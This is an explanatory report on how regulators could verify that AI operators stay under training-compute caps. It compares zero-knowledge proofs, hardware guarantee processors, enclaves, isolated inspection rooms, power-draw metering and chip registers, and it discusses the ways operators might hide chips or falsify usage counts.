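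In the most recent test, Binance reportedly lost about $6.3 billion in an exploit on October 29, 2026. The details come from a news site that publishes AI-written articles, so they may be unreliable. Basis Desk's *Binance Releases ZK Reserve Proof After Hack* (2026) reports that Binance published a zero-knowledge proof for ten tokens within five days and pledged its own funds to cover the loss. By November 13, a new snapshot showed that Binance held more of the dollar-linked token USDT than it owed customers, but customers couldn't yet check that the snapshot included their own balances (Basis Desk's *Binance Covers $6.3B Exploit, Awaits ZK Reserves Proof* (2026)). The earlier monthly proofs could not have warned of the exploit, because a proof of reserves at the start of October can't predict a loss at the end of the month.

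### Few customers check

Customers have to catch omissions themselves. To do this at Binance, they download a program from GitHub, log in, find the verification page, download their data and run the program. *LPOR* (2026) lists poor usability for ordinary customers as a main weakness of Merkle-tree proofs.

Even if each customer has only a 1% chance of checking, an exchange that leaves out 69 customers has, in theory, a 50% chance of being caught, and one that leaves out 500 is almost certain to be. Jump Crypto's *Statistical Attacks on Proof of Solvency* (2022) explains why these odds are too optimistic. Exchanges can predict who will check, because customers log in to the exchange to start the process. They can also dismiss a few complaints as mistakes, since customers often forget trades they made around the date of the snapshot.

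Jump Crypto calculated how many accounts an exchange could leave out and still have a 90% chance of escaping detection if 1% of all customers check.

| How well the exchange can avoid customers who might check | One complaint is enough to catch it | It takes 50 complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 10 accounts | 4,122 accounts |
| Avoids 90% of them | 105 | 41,183 |
| Avoids 99% of them | 1,054 | 411,795 |

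Jump Crypto doesn't claim that the extreme cases are realistic. But *Security Analysis of Summa Proof of Solvency*, by qpzm, points out that dormant accounts are an easy target. Active customers can be fooled too if they check only occasionally. Xin and colleagues describe an exchange that reduces a customer's recorded balance after she checks, publishes a smaller total, and restores the balance before she checks again. Their system, *Notus*, prevents this by proving that each new version of the records follows correctly from the last, so a customer who skips several periods can catch up with a single check. Updating a million accounts took about three minutes on eight 32-core machines.

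A customer who finds an error can't prove it. She logs in with a password, so she has no signed record of her balance, and the exchange can say she is lying. Some customers may also lie to hurt an exchange they dislike. Dagher and colleagues think settling such disputes will probably require legal regulation.

### Who would notice a missing chip?

Xin and colleagues note that an exchange gains nothing by overstating its debts. The same is true of an operator overstating its total usage under a cap, and both want their totals to look small. But an exchange has millions of customers who would lose money if it left them out, while an operator's total covers chips, which lose nothing by being left out and sit in the operator's own building.

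For chips on the register, the verifier can see which readings are missing, so it doesn't need anyone like an exchange's customers to check for omissions. Verifiers have no equivalent list for an exchange, because nobody outside the exchange knows who all its customers are. Signed counts also help with disputes, provided that somebody other than the operator has a copy. An exchange's customers lack this kind of evidence.

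Running counts deal with two more of the exchanges' problems. Borrowing assets for a day can make an exchange look solvent because solvency is measured at a single moment, whereas a compute cap covers all usage between two counts. If B reported too low a count in one quarter, the missing usage would appear in the next. But if B knew in advance when an inspector would count its chips, it could still move some of them elsewhere first.

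An unregistered chip is like a customer left out of an exchange's total, except that there may be no customer to notice the omission. If B rents its chips out, each renter could check that B's total includes the chips it used. The verifier could also secretly rent chips from B, much as Jump Crypto suggested that auditors pose as ordinary customers. But B could register every chip it rents out and leave out the ones it uses itself. A renter that wanted to hide a large training run would also want its chips left out. If a developer trains its models on its own unregistered chips, the only people likely to notice are its employees, the chips' seller and anyone watching the building's power supply.

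## Would trusted hardware be simpler than a proof?

An operator doesn't need a cryptographic proof if the verifier trusts a machine that reads the logs privately and signs only the verdict. The machine does ordinary arithmetic, so nobody has to prove millions of signature checks, but both sides have to trust it. It could be a monitoring processor sealed in with each AI chip, an enclave that the operator can buy today, or a pair of computers in a guarded room, one brought by each side.

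### Receipts that don't count the same work twice

Petrie and colleagues use the term "guarantee processor" for the second processor in each chip's enclosure, which signs the receipts for FLOP. Adding up the receipts would overstate the total. Suppose chip 1 does 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip 2, which does 1,000 more and sends back a result labelled 3,000. If chip 1 adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips did only 3,000. To avoid this, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes sending a list instead of a total. Each chip gets a new ID when it powers on, and the list shows the FLOP done under each ID. A processor that receives a list compares it with its own and keeps the higher figure for each ID. Chip 1's list then shows 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for chip 2. If chip 1 does another 500 and sends its result again, chip 2 replaces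 2,000 with 2,500, and the total is 3,500.

The list includes all the work that could have influenced a result, so it can include too much. Unrelated work on the same chip counts until someone turns the chip off long enough to clear its memory. The list can also omit work that was needed. If a chip generates practice answers for training and sends none of them on, its work may never appear, even though the operator had to discard many bad answers to find the good ones.

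Outside data could still hide earlier training, so one remedy is to require a waiting period before a new run can use it. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a three-month wait, the report estimates that reaching 10^27 FLOP would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. Honest developers would also have to wait three months to use fresh data, unless an auditor vouched for it.

The receipts still depend on each chip's own count. The guarantee processor could get this count from the chip's counters, from the code sent to the chip or from its power draw. It could also redo a random part of the calculations. Keeping up with one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip would take about 0.5% of the chip's computing power.

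Changing the rule would require a software update signed by an agreed number of parties, such as three out of five. Operators could ignore an update they disliked, so the designers also describe a stricter version in which each chip needs a regularly renewed licence that specifies the oldest software the chip may run. A chip without a valid licence would stop working.

The report's target is a system that adds no more than 1–2% to costs in typical use, and it estimates that an outside team could develop a working one for $10 million to $100 million. If the parts fit existing servers easily, deployment could take two to four years. If manufacturers had to build them into new chips, replacing the older chips used for frontier AI would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of that work.

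### Enclaves on today's chips

Enclaves are already commercially available. When operator B starts a program in one, the processor encrypts the program's memory with a key B can't read. It also hashes the loaded software and signs the hash with a key certified by the manufacturer. The verifier checks that the hash matches the program both sides agreed on. The verifier also sends a fresh random number with each request, so B can't reuse an old answer.

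The agreed program could run the same check that B would otherwise prove. An ordinary processor core would take about three minutes to check B's 1.8 million daily readings, whereas the earlier estimates for a proof ranged from seven minutes to 76 days. B can read the program beforehand to confirm that it releases only the verdict.

A more ambitious version runs the AI work itself in an enclave, so the attestation covers what the chips computed as well as the sum. Nvidia's data-centre chips have a confidential mode for this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared identical jobs on a server of eight B200 chips with the mode on and off. Well-configured inference ran 1% to 3% slower with it on, but some common settings slowed inference by 30% or 40%. Training ran 10% to 13% slower because the chips have to encrypt the data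 they constantly exchange. The company behind the study, Confidential.ai, sells enclave services. The tests covered only one server, so they don't show how much the mode would slow a cluster of thousands of chips, and they didn't measure security.

Confidential mode also makes metering harder, because Nvidia's profiling tools stop tracing the GPU in this mode so that the measurements don't leak protected data. A meter would therefore need a counter that Nvidia had designed for the purpose. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) describes a precedent on ordinary processors, an older research system called AccTEE that counts the instructions a customer's program runs in an enclave and produces an attested usage log.

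Another gap is that an attestation covers only one program on a machine. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that an operator could start a second enclave on the same machine and run an unmonitored model in it. If 10,000 chips each do 10^15 FLOP per second, diverting 1% of their capacity would be enough to train a model with 10^24 FLOP in roughly 100 days. For checking a cap on total usage, a signed count from the chip is therefore better evidence than an attested job. Ansari judges that attestation of AI workloads still needs research before governments could rely on it.

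Enclaves can also fail because of misconfiguration or software flaws. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes recent attacks on two companies that use enclaves to keep customers' AI conversations private. One company had left a server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At the other, attackers exploited a flaw in software running inside the enclave. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software these companies rely on, and volunteers do most of the checking. A program that adds up readings would be far smaller than an AI service and much easier to audit, but the operator could still misconfigure the machine running it.

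### One enclave for several operators

Operators A, B and C could send their logs to a shared enclave, which would report only that their total of 109 was over the cap of 100. Each would need to know that no one else's code could copy its log. The design by Thijsman and colleagues runs each party's code in its own sandbox inside the protected machine. A manifest lists the participants, their code, the paths data can take and the permitted outputs. The hardware includes the manifest in its attestation, and nobody can change it while the machine is running. Microsoft's Azure clean rooms, a commercial service for similar joint computations, instead keep their rules in an outside service, where participants can vote to change them.

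The prototype, on AMD processors, ran some tests at nearly full speed and others at about half speed. Thijsman and colleagues say cryptographic methods are at least thousands of times slower, but that figure is for general software. Securely comparing three totals takes only about ten seconds between continents, so an enclave would save A, B and C very little time.

The enclave is more useful for finding a customer that has split its work among the three operators. Cryptographic matching requires each operator to process every list with a secret exponent, while an enclave program that reads all three lists can do the matching in a few lines of code. But anyone who broke into the enclave could read all three customer lists. The enclave's host also has physical access to it, so none of the three operators should host it.

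The host could also cheat by restarting the enclave and running it repeatedly with made-up figures for the other operators, which could let it narrow down B's total. The manifest should therefore include commitments to the operators' signed totals, so that the enclave accepts only those figures.

### A room that neither side has to trust alone

Cankaya doubts that rival states will ever agree on a chip they both trust. Researchers have hidden a malicious change in a chip by altering only the impurities in its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. His design therefore lets each side rely on its own computer.

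The operator keeps all the evidence, and the verifier holds only hashes of it. Devices on the network cables hash everything that enters or leaves the cluster. A splitter, which can be as simple as two fused glass fibres, gives the operator a copy of whatever the verifier receives. The operator recomputes the hashes to confirm that the devices sent nothing else. The operator also converts the light signal to electricity and back, then sends it on at a different time. The conversion removes any message hidden in the light itself.

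Later, the verifier picks random hashes and sends its choices through a one-way link to an isolated room in the operator's building. The operator supplies the matching data. The room holds at least three computers, one each from the operator, the verifier and a third party. Each computer compares the data with the hashes, reruns the computation and checks whether the computation followed the rules. A verdict leaves the room only if they all agree.

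Rerunning AI work takes more computing power than a small, secure computer has, so each one can pass the work to an ordinary, untrusted AI chip. It gives the chip the inputs but not the answer the operator claimed, so a compromised chip can't pass the test by copying that answer.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that checking 3,200 samples would give a 96% chance of catching an operator that had falsified 0.1% of its records.

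Sampling can't support a cap on a total. But if the chips sign their readings, B's log for the quarter is small enough for the three computers to check in full. They could add up all 1.8 million readings in minutes and release only the word "under" or "over", without any new cryptography.

Without signed readings, the verifier would have to rely on devices that monitor the network cables. Cankaya and colleagues place theirs on the cluster's links to the outside world, to catch an operator exporting the results of a hidden run. Watching the training directly would require devices on the much faster links inside the cluster.

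The room also has to protect the operator from the verifier, whose programmable computer sits next to the operator's model weights and customer data. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter, so guards and sensors have to watch the room constantly. He wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to be deployable within weeks or months. The proposal is still a working draft, and basic questions remain open, such as how to install and power the equipment securely.

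### How the options compare

| | Guarantee processors | Enclave that reads the logs | Isolated room | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Goal of 1–2% extra | Minutes on an ordinary processor | Goal of under 10% of the hardware's cost, plus guards | Seconds to months on a few machines |
| Readiness | Proposal, at least two to four years away | On sale, but not proven against a determined owner | Many parts on sale, no complete system | Proof software in use, some of it still a prototype |
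| Changing the rule | Agreed number of parties sign an update | Both sides approve a new program | Both sides approve a new program, which can also recheck old records | Easy with a zkVM, hard with signed commitments unless the rule is a sum |
| Who must be trusted | Makers of the processor and enclosure | Enclave's manufacturer | Each side's own computer, and the people guarding the room | Mathematicians' assumptions and the proof software |
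| What leaks on failure | Possibly model weights and training data | Every log the enclave has read | Data brought into the room | Usually nothing, but a false claim can pass |

All four options need a complete register of chips. All except the guarantee processors also need chips that sign an honest count, unless the room reruns the work itself.

The last row is the best argument for cryptography. A flaw in a proof system could let B cheat, but B's readings would normally stay hidden. A broken enclave could expose the readings and also let B forge the verdict, because anyone with the enclave's signing key could approve any total.

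An enclave may be good enough for a company reporting to its own regulator. *Technical Options* makes a similar judgment, because a company would find it hard to hide from its own government a major effort to defeat the hardware. Between rival states, B's government could be the attacker, so a proof or an isolated room would be safer. Proving a sum takes very little computing power, so the enclave's speed is a weak reason to accept having to trust the hardware. The case for hardware is much stronger when the claim is about the training itself, since full proofs of training are still far too slow.

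### Does private monitoring make surveillance easier?

Gloria Z wrote the post on enclaves as a fellow in the technical governance programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Cankaya also works, but doesn't speak for the institute. The post calls mass surveillance in the name of AI governance one of the worst possible outcomes, but argues that privacy and verification needn't conflict. Software in an enclave could apply access controls and safety filters to every request, and the attestation would show this without anyone reading users' conversations. Auditors could use the same method to check that a government wasn't using AI for surveillance.

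Some readers disagreed. One argued that monitoring that preserves privacy is close to monitoring that destroys it, and that agencies wanting to spy on everyone would insist their systems were harmless. Another pointed out that companies have spent decades using enclaves to enforce copy protection against their own customers. A third unintentionally strengthened the objection by suggesting that new AI chips should run only software approved by a central authority, much as iPhones run only apps approved by Apple. Under that scheme, nobody would need to account for computing power.

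Petrie and colleagues admit that a global system for controlling computing power would have "significant potential for abuse". They reply that devices that only verify claims, without enforcing rules, would give states no new coercive power. They would require several major states to approve any enforced rule. The original idea for their devices included a stronger safeguard, a permanent ban on updates that force chips to report on their users. Petrie and colleagues think such a ban is probably infeasible in early versions, and see little guarantee that the rule-makers would agree to limit their own power.

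That concession makes the objection hard to dismiss for guarantee processors that need a licence to run. A coalition of states could change the rule from "stay under 10^26 FLOP" to "name your customers", and an operator that refused the update could no longer use its chips. With signed commitments, the verifier can learn only about sums of readings, so a government that wanted customers' names would have to demand them openly.

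Cankaya's design has a different weakness, because the operator has to store customers' requests for as long as the agreement requires, even though the verifier never sees them. Police or courts could then demand records that the operator might otherwise have deleted. A cap on total FLOP avoids this problem because the operator only has to keep the chips' readings.

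## What must still be trusted?

A valid proof can rest on false readings. Suppose B again ran its chips at 80% of peak and used 1.24×10^26 FLOP, but every chip's counter missed a fifth of the operations. The signed readings would add up to 9.95×10^25, just under the cap of 10^26, and B's proof would pass. Even if the cryptography is sound, the verifier must trust that the counter measures the right thing, each signing key stays in its chip, the manufacturer issued no duplicate keys, the register lists every chip, no unregistered chip is running, and the verifier's own software works as claimed.

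### Counting the right operations

An accurate counter can still miss work if it counts only some kinds of operation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that Nvidia's older A100 chip can do at most 19.5 trillion operations per second on 32-bit floating-point numbers but 624 trillion on 8-bit integers. Integer operations aren't FLOP, so a counter that recorded only FLOP would read zero while the chip processed integers at full speed. The revoked US order avoided this by counting both kinds.

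The operator can also change the count. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that current commercial GPUs have no tamper-evident way to record usage. Even the H100 has no sealed log, and anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress its counters. B has full control of the host computers for all 20,000 of its chips.

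Monfared and colleagues tested a way to estimate usage without relying on the counters. The verifier sends the chip a fresh puzzle, such as multiplying two random matrices, and times the answer. An idle chip answers within a known time, while a chip busy with other work takes longer. The researchers describe the results as rough indicators, not proofs. An operator could evade the test by pausing its hidden job whenever a puzzle arrived, unless the puzzles came so often that they took up much of the chip's time.

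### How close is a trustworthy meter?

In April 2026, Ansari put on-chip metering on the third of four readiness levels, for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. The review compares three designs:

- Thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip each count down an allowance and disable part of the chip when it runs out. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors would take up less than 1% of an H100, but Ansari doubts that blocks this small leave room for defences against physical attack.
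- A guarantee processor sits with the chip in a sealed enclosure. This is easier to protect, but one successful break defeats it.
- The meter reuses the H100's existing counters, which engineers built for debugging. This is the cheapest design and the weakest against a cheat.

Ansari suggests using the existing counters for domestic rules, where operators cooperate, and the sealed processor for treaties. One estimate in the review is that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a meter, and another four years to get it into enough data centres. If they started now, they would finish in 2032 at the earliest.

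Little seems to have changed since April. Kimpson and colleagues, in a version of their paper dated November 18, write that the tamper-resistant parts such a meter needs don't exist yet. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an undated forum post, mentions an early demonstration of a guarantee processor in November 2024 but reports no active projects. The post may be out of date, because *AViD Workshop 2026* lists three organisations that were hiring in May to build prototypes of verification systems.

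Enclaves have advanced faster. Ansari reported that Nvidia's confidential mode couldn't cover a job spread over several GPUs. Asad and Grunseid report that on Blackwell servers it now encrypts the links between GPUs too. This protects the data but doesn't provide a trustworthy counter.

### Checking the count from outside

A verifier can also put its own sensors outside the chip, where the operator's software can't alter the signal. For example, Kimpson's monitor uses a GPU's supply current to detect training hidden among declared inference. In 23.4 hours of recordings, it flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

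These results concern the kind of work a chip is doing. To enforce a cap, the verifier must know how much work it did, which is harder to tell from electricity use. Kimpson and colleagues found that the energy per operation varies too much for a chip's total energy use to put a good upper limit on its total work. On an A100, one 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers involved. Operations on zeros, for example, switch fewer transistors.

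Suppose an operator declares 100 such operations. An honest run might use 219 picojoules, so the verifier has to accept that much. A cheat could do the declared work on low-energy numbers for 110 picojoules and spend the other 109 on hidden work. The cheapest hidden operation, on 8-bit integers, takes 0.51 picojoules, so the spare energy pays for about 214 of them. In general,

hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × spread in energy per declared operation + uncertainty in idle energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

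The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. Under both limits, the worst case comes when the declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity, close to B's 40%. The meter then can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because the chip does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

That is an upper bound, and a real cheat might not reach every extreme at once. To see how much was achievable, Kimpson and colleagues built cheating runs that used the same energy as honest ones. In the most successful run, they declared 22% of the chip's capacity and hid another 41%, so the chip did nearly three times the declared work.

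A verifier that knows or assumes more can lower the bound:

| What the verifier knows or assumes (each row adds to the one above) | Hidden work it can't rule out, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work needs, from rerunning it | 0.34 |
| Hidden work uses as much energy per operation as a real language model | 0.071 |
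| The chip never cooled down during the period | 0.059 |

Rerunning the work helps only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed, which changes the energy per operation. Nobody has a deployable way to check that speed in someone else's data centre, and without that check the bound stays at about 1. If B's chips behaved like an A100, even the last row would leave room for about 9×10^24 hidden operations a quarter, just below the European threshold. Kimpson and colleagues measured chips individually, using the chips' own energy counters, and haven't worked out how to extend the bound to a whole data centre.

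A power meter could catch a chip that was reported as idle while training at full speed, but it couldn't verify total compute precisely enough to enforce a cap. Sensors are still worth having. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, attestations from hardware inside an adversary's data centre are unlikely to be enough against a state, and outside sensors are less likely to leak trade secrets because their readings are coarse.

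### Who else could sign for a chip?

A signed reading is evidence only if the signing key has never left the chip. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from commercial hardware. An operator that did this could sign any reading on an ordinary computer, and its proofs would still pass.

Manufacturers don't promise to prevent physical attacks of this type. Intel repeats in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) that its protections don't cover them. Allen and colleagues explain that enclave designers gave up resistance to physical attack in exchange for speed, so customers have to trust the cloud company as well as the chip maker. That may suit a customer renting a server, but under a compute cap, the verifier is checking the company that has physical access.

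Ansari argues that a meter needn't be impossible to break as long as an attack leaves evidence, which is the standard nuclear inspectors use. This could work quite well for a cap. Suppose B runs every chip at full speed and uses 1.56×10^26 FLOP. It then has to hide at least 5.6×10^25 FLOP, the output of more than 7,100 chips. An inspector who examined 10 of B's 20,000 chips at random would have about a 1% chance of missing all the altered ones. If B exceeded the cap by a tenth, it could hide the excess by altering about 1,300 chips, and the inspector would have to examine about 70 to be as confident.

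The inspector also needs a test that reveals the cheating. One option is to connect directly to the chip and have it sign its running total along with a fresh random number. If B has been submitting lower counts signed elsewhere, the chip's total will be higher than the total B reported. To pass, B would have to alter the counter as well as copy the key.

Inspections are much weaker against a compromised supply chain, which Ansari considers the more serious threat from a state. A hidden change made during design or manufacturing affects a whole production run, so an inspector comparing one chip with another would see no difference.

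The manufacturer also controls the keys. *EnclaveX* describes the arrangement on Nvidia's Hopper chips, the H100's generation. *EnclaveX* (2026) explains that the GPU creates a signing key when it boots and certifies it with a permanent identity key embedded in the chip, which Nvidia's certificates vouch for in turn. Duplicates could help an operator in several ways:

- If someone at the manufacturer kept a copy of an identity key, B could sign as that chip without ever opening it.
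- If two chips shared a key, B could register one and use the other freely.
- If a key for a nonexistent chip got onto the register, B could use it to sign a sealed negative reading and lower its total.

An inspector could look for shared keys by having every chip in a building sign at the same moment, and a range proof on each reading would rule out negative readings. But nobody outside the manufacturer can confirm that it kept no copies of the keys. A chip could instead derive its identity from tiny physical irregularities unique to that chip, so the manufacturer would have no list of keys to copy. Ansari reports that this technique needs more research.

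### Chips that nobody registered

A chip register could start from manufacturers' sales records. Ansari considers such a register achievable in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips as of 2023. The register would also need a rule for removing chips. B could report 1,000 chips as scrapped and run them somewhere else, so the verifier should count them as running at full speed until an inspector has seen them destroyed.

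Location checks would make it harder to move registered chips. A trusted server sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method can't find an unregistered chip, and it fails if the operator has copied the chip's key to a computer near the server.

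A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would require such checks on exported AI chips, through inspections, company attestations or location signals. The chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia privately told one of the bill's sponsors, Congressman Bill Foster, that it could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing from Nvidia, which hasn't commented.

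The Chip Security Act isn't law yet. Lawmakers want to attach it to the annual defence bill, and on December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a set of chip measures for that bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and covers only chips abroad, so it wouldn't help to build a register of chips in American data centres. Rehman, who has no legal background, also objects that the audits are only "periodic" and so might not be unannounced.

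The hardest assumption to check is that no chip runs outside the register. Satellites can miss sites below about 10 megawatts, and the image classifier behind that figure missed all four such sites in its test sample, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Large sites stand out because of their cooling towers, but a site with 1,000 H100s can use the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. Electricity records aren't conclusive either, because a steady 10-megawatt load could be a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill, and smaller loads blend in with those of ordinary businesses.

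A site near the limit of detection could seriously undermine a cap. Based on Heim and colleagues' estimate of what a large run needs, 10,000 H100s could pass the European threshold in about two months and the American one in a year and a half. Koopmanschap and Barten couldn't rule out a deliberately concealed cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They estimate that roughly a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after further work to trace their owners. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies might find some of these, but we can't tell how many from public information.

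### The verifier's own software

An attacker could tamper with the verifier's software so that it accepts a false proof, and the operator may fear that the software collects more data than it should. A threshold proof largely avoids the second problem, because if the proof system hides the readings, the software can extract nothing from the proof beyond the threshold result. The operator can also easily expose a dishonest verdict by giving the proof to a third party, who can check it against the same register and cap.

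Equipment on the operator's premises is riskier for the operator, because a sensor or network tap might record more than the agreement allows and send it out. Participants in *AViD Workshop 2026* suggested publishing sensor designs so that both sides could inspect them. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* outlines a design much like Cankaya's, in which the only parts both sides have to trust are simple analogue components that they can inspect. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration version of their network device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

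### Who has to trust whom

The first row applies to every method that uses signed readings, and the others show what each method adds.

| Method | Whom or what the verifier has to trust | Whom or what the operator has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Any method using signed readings | The chips' counters and keys, their manufacturer, and whoever keeps the register | The manufacturer, if a chip could secretly send out data |
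| Threshold proof | The authors of the proof software, and the mathematics behind it | The same authors, to keep the readings hidden |
| Secure aggregation | Every operator to enter its true figure, unless the protocol checks it against signed readings. With Prio, every server | The other participants not to pool what they know. With Prio, at least one server |
| Coarse report | The operator's own total and noise, unless a proof covers them | Everyone who sees the reports not to combine them with other information |
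| Enclave | The enclave's manufacturer, the authors of the program inside, and whoever has physical access to the machine | The same people, because anyone who breaks in can read the logs |
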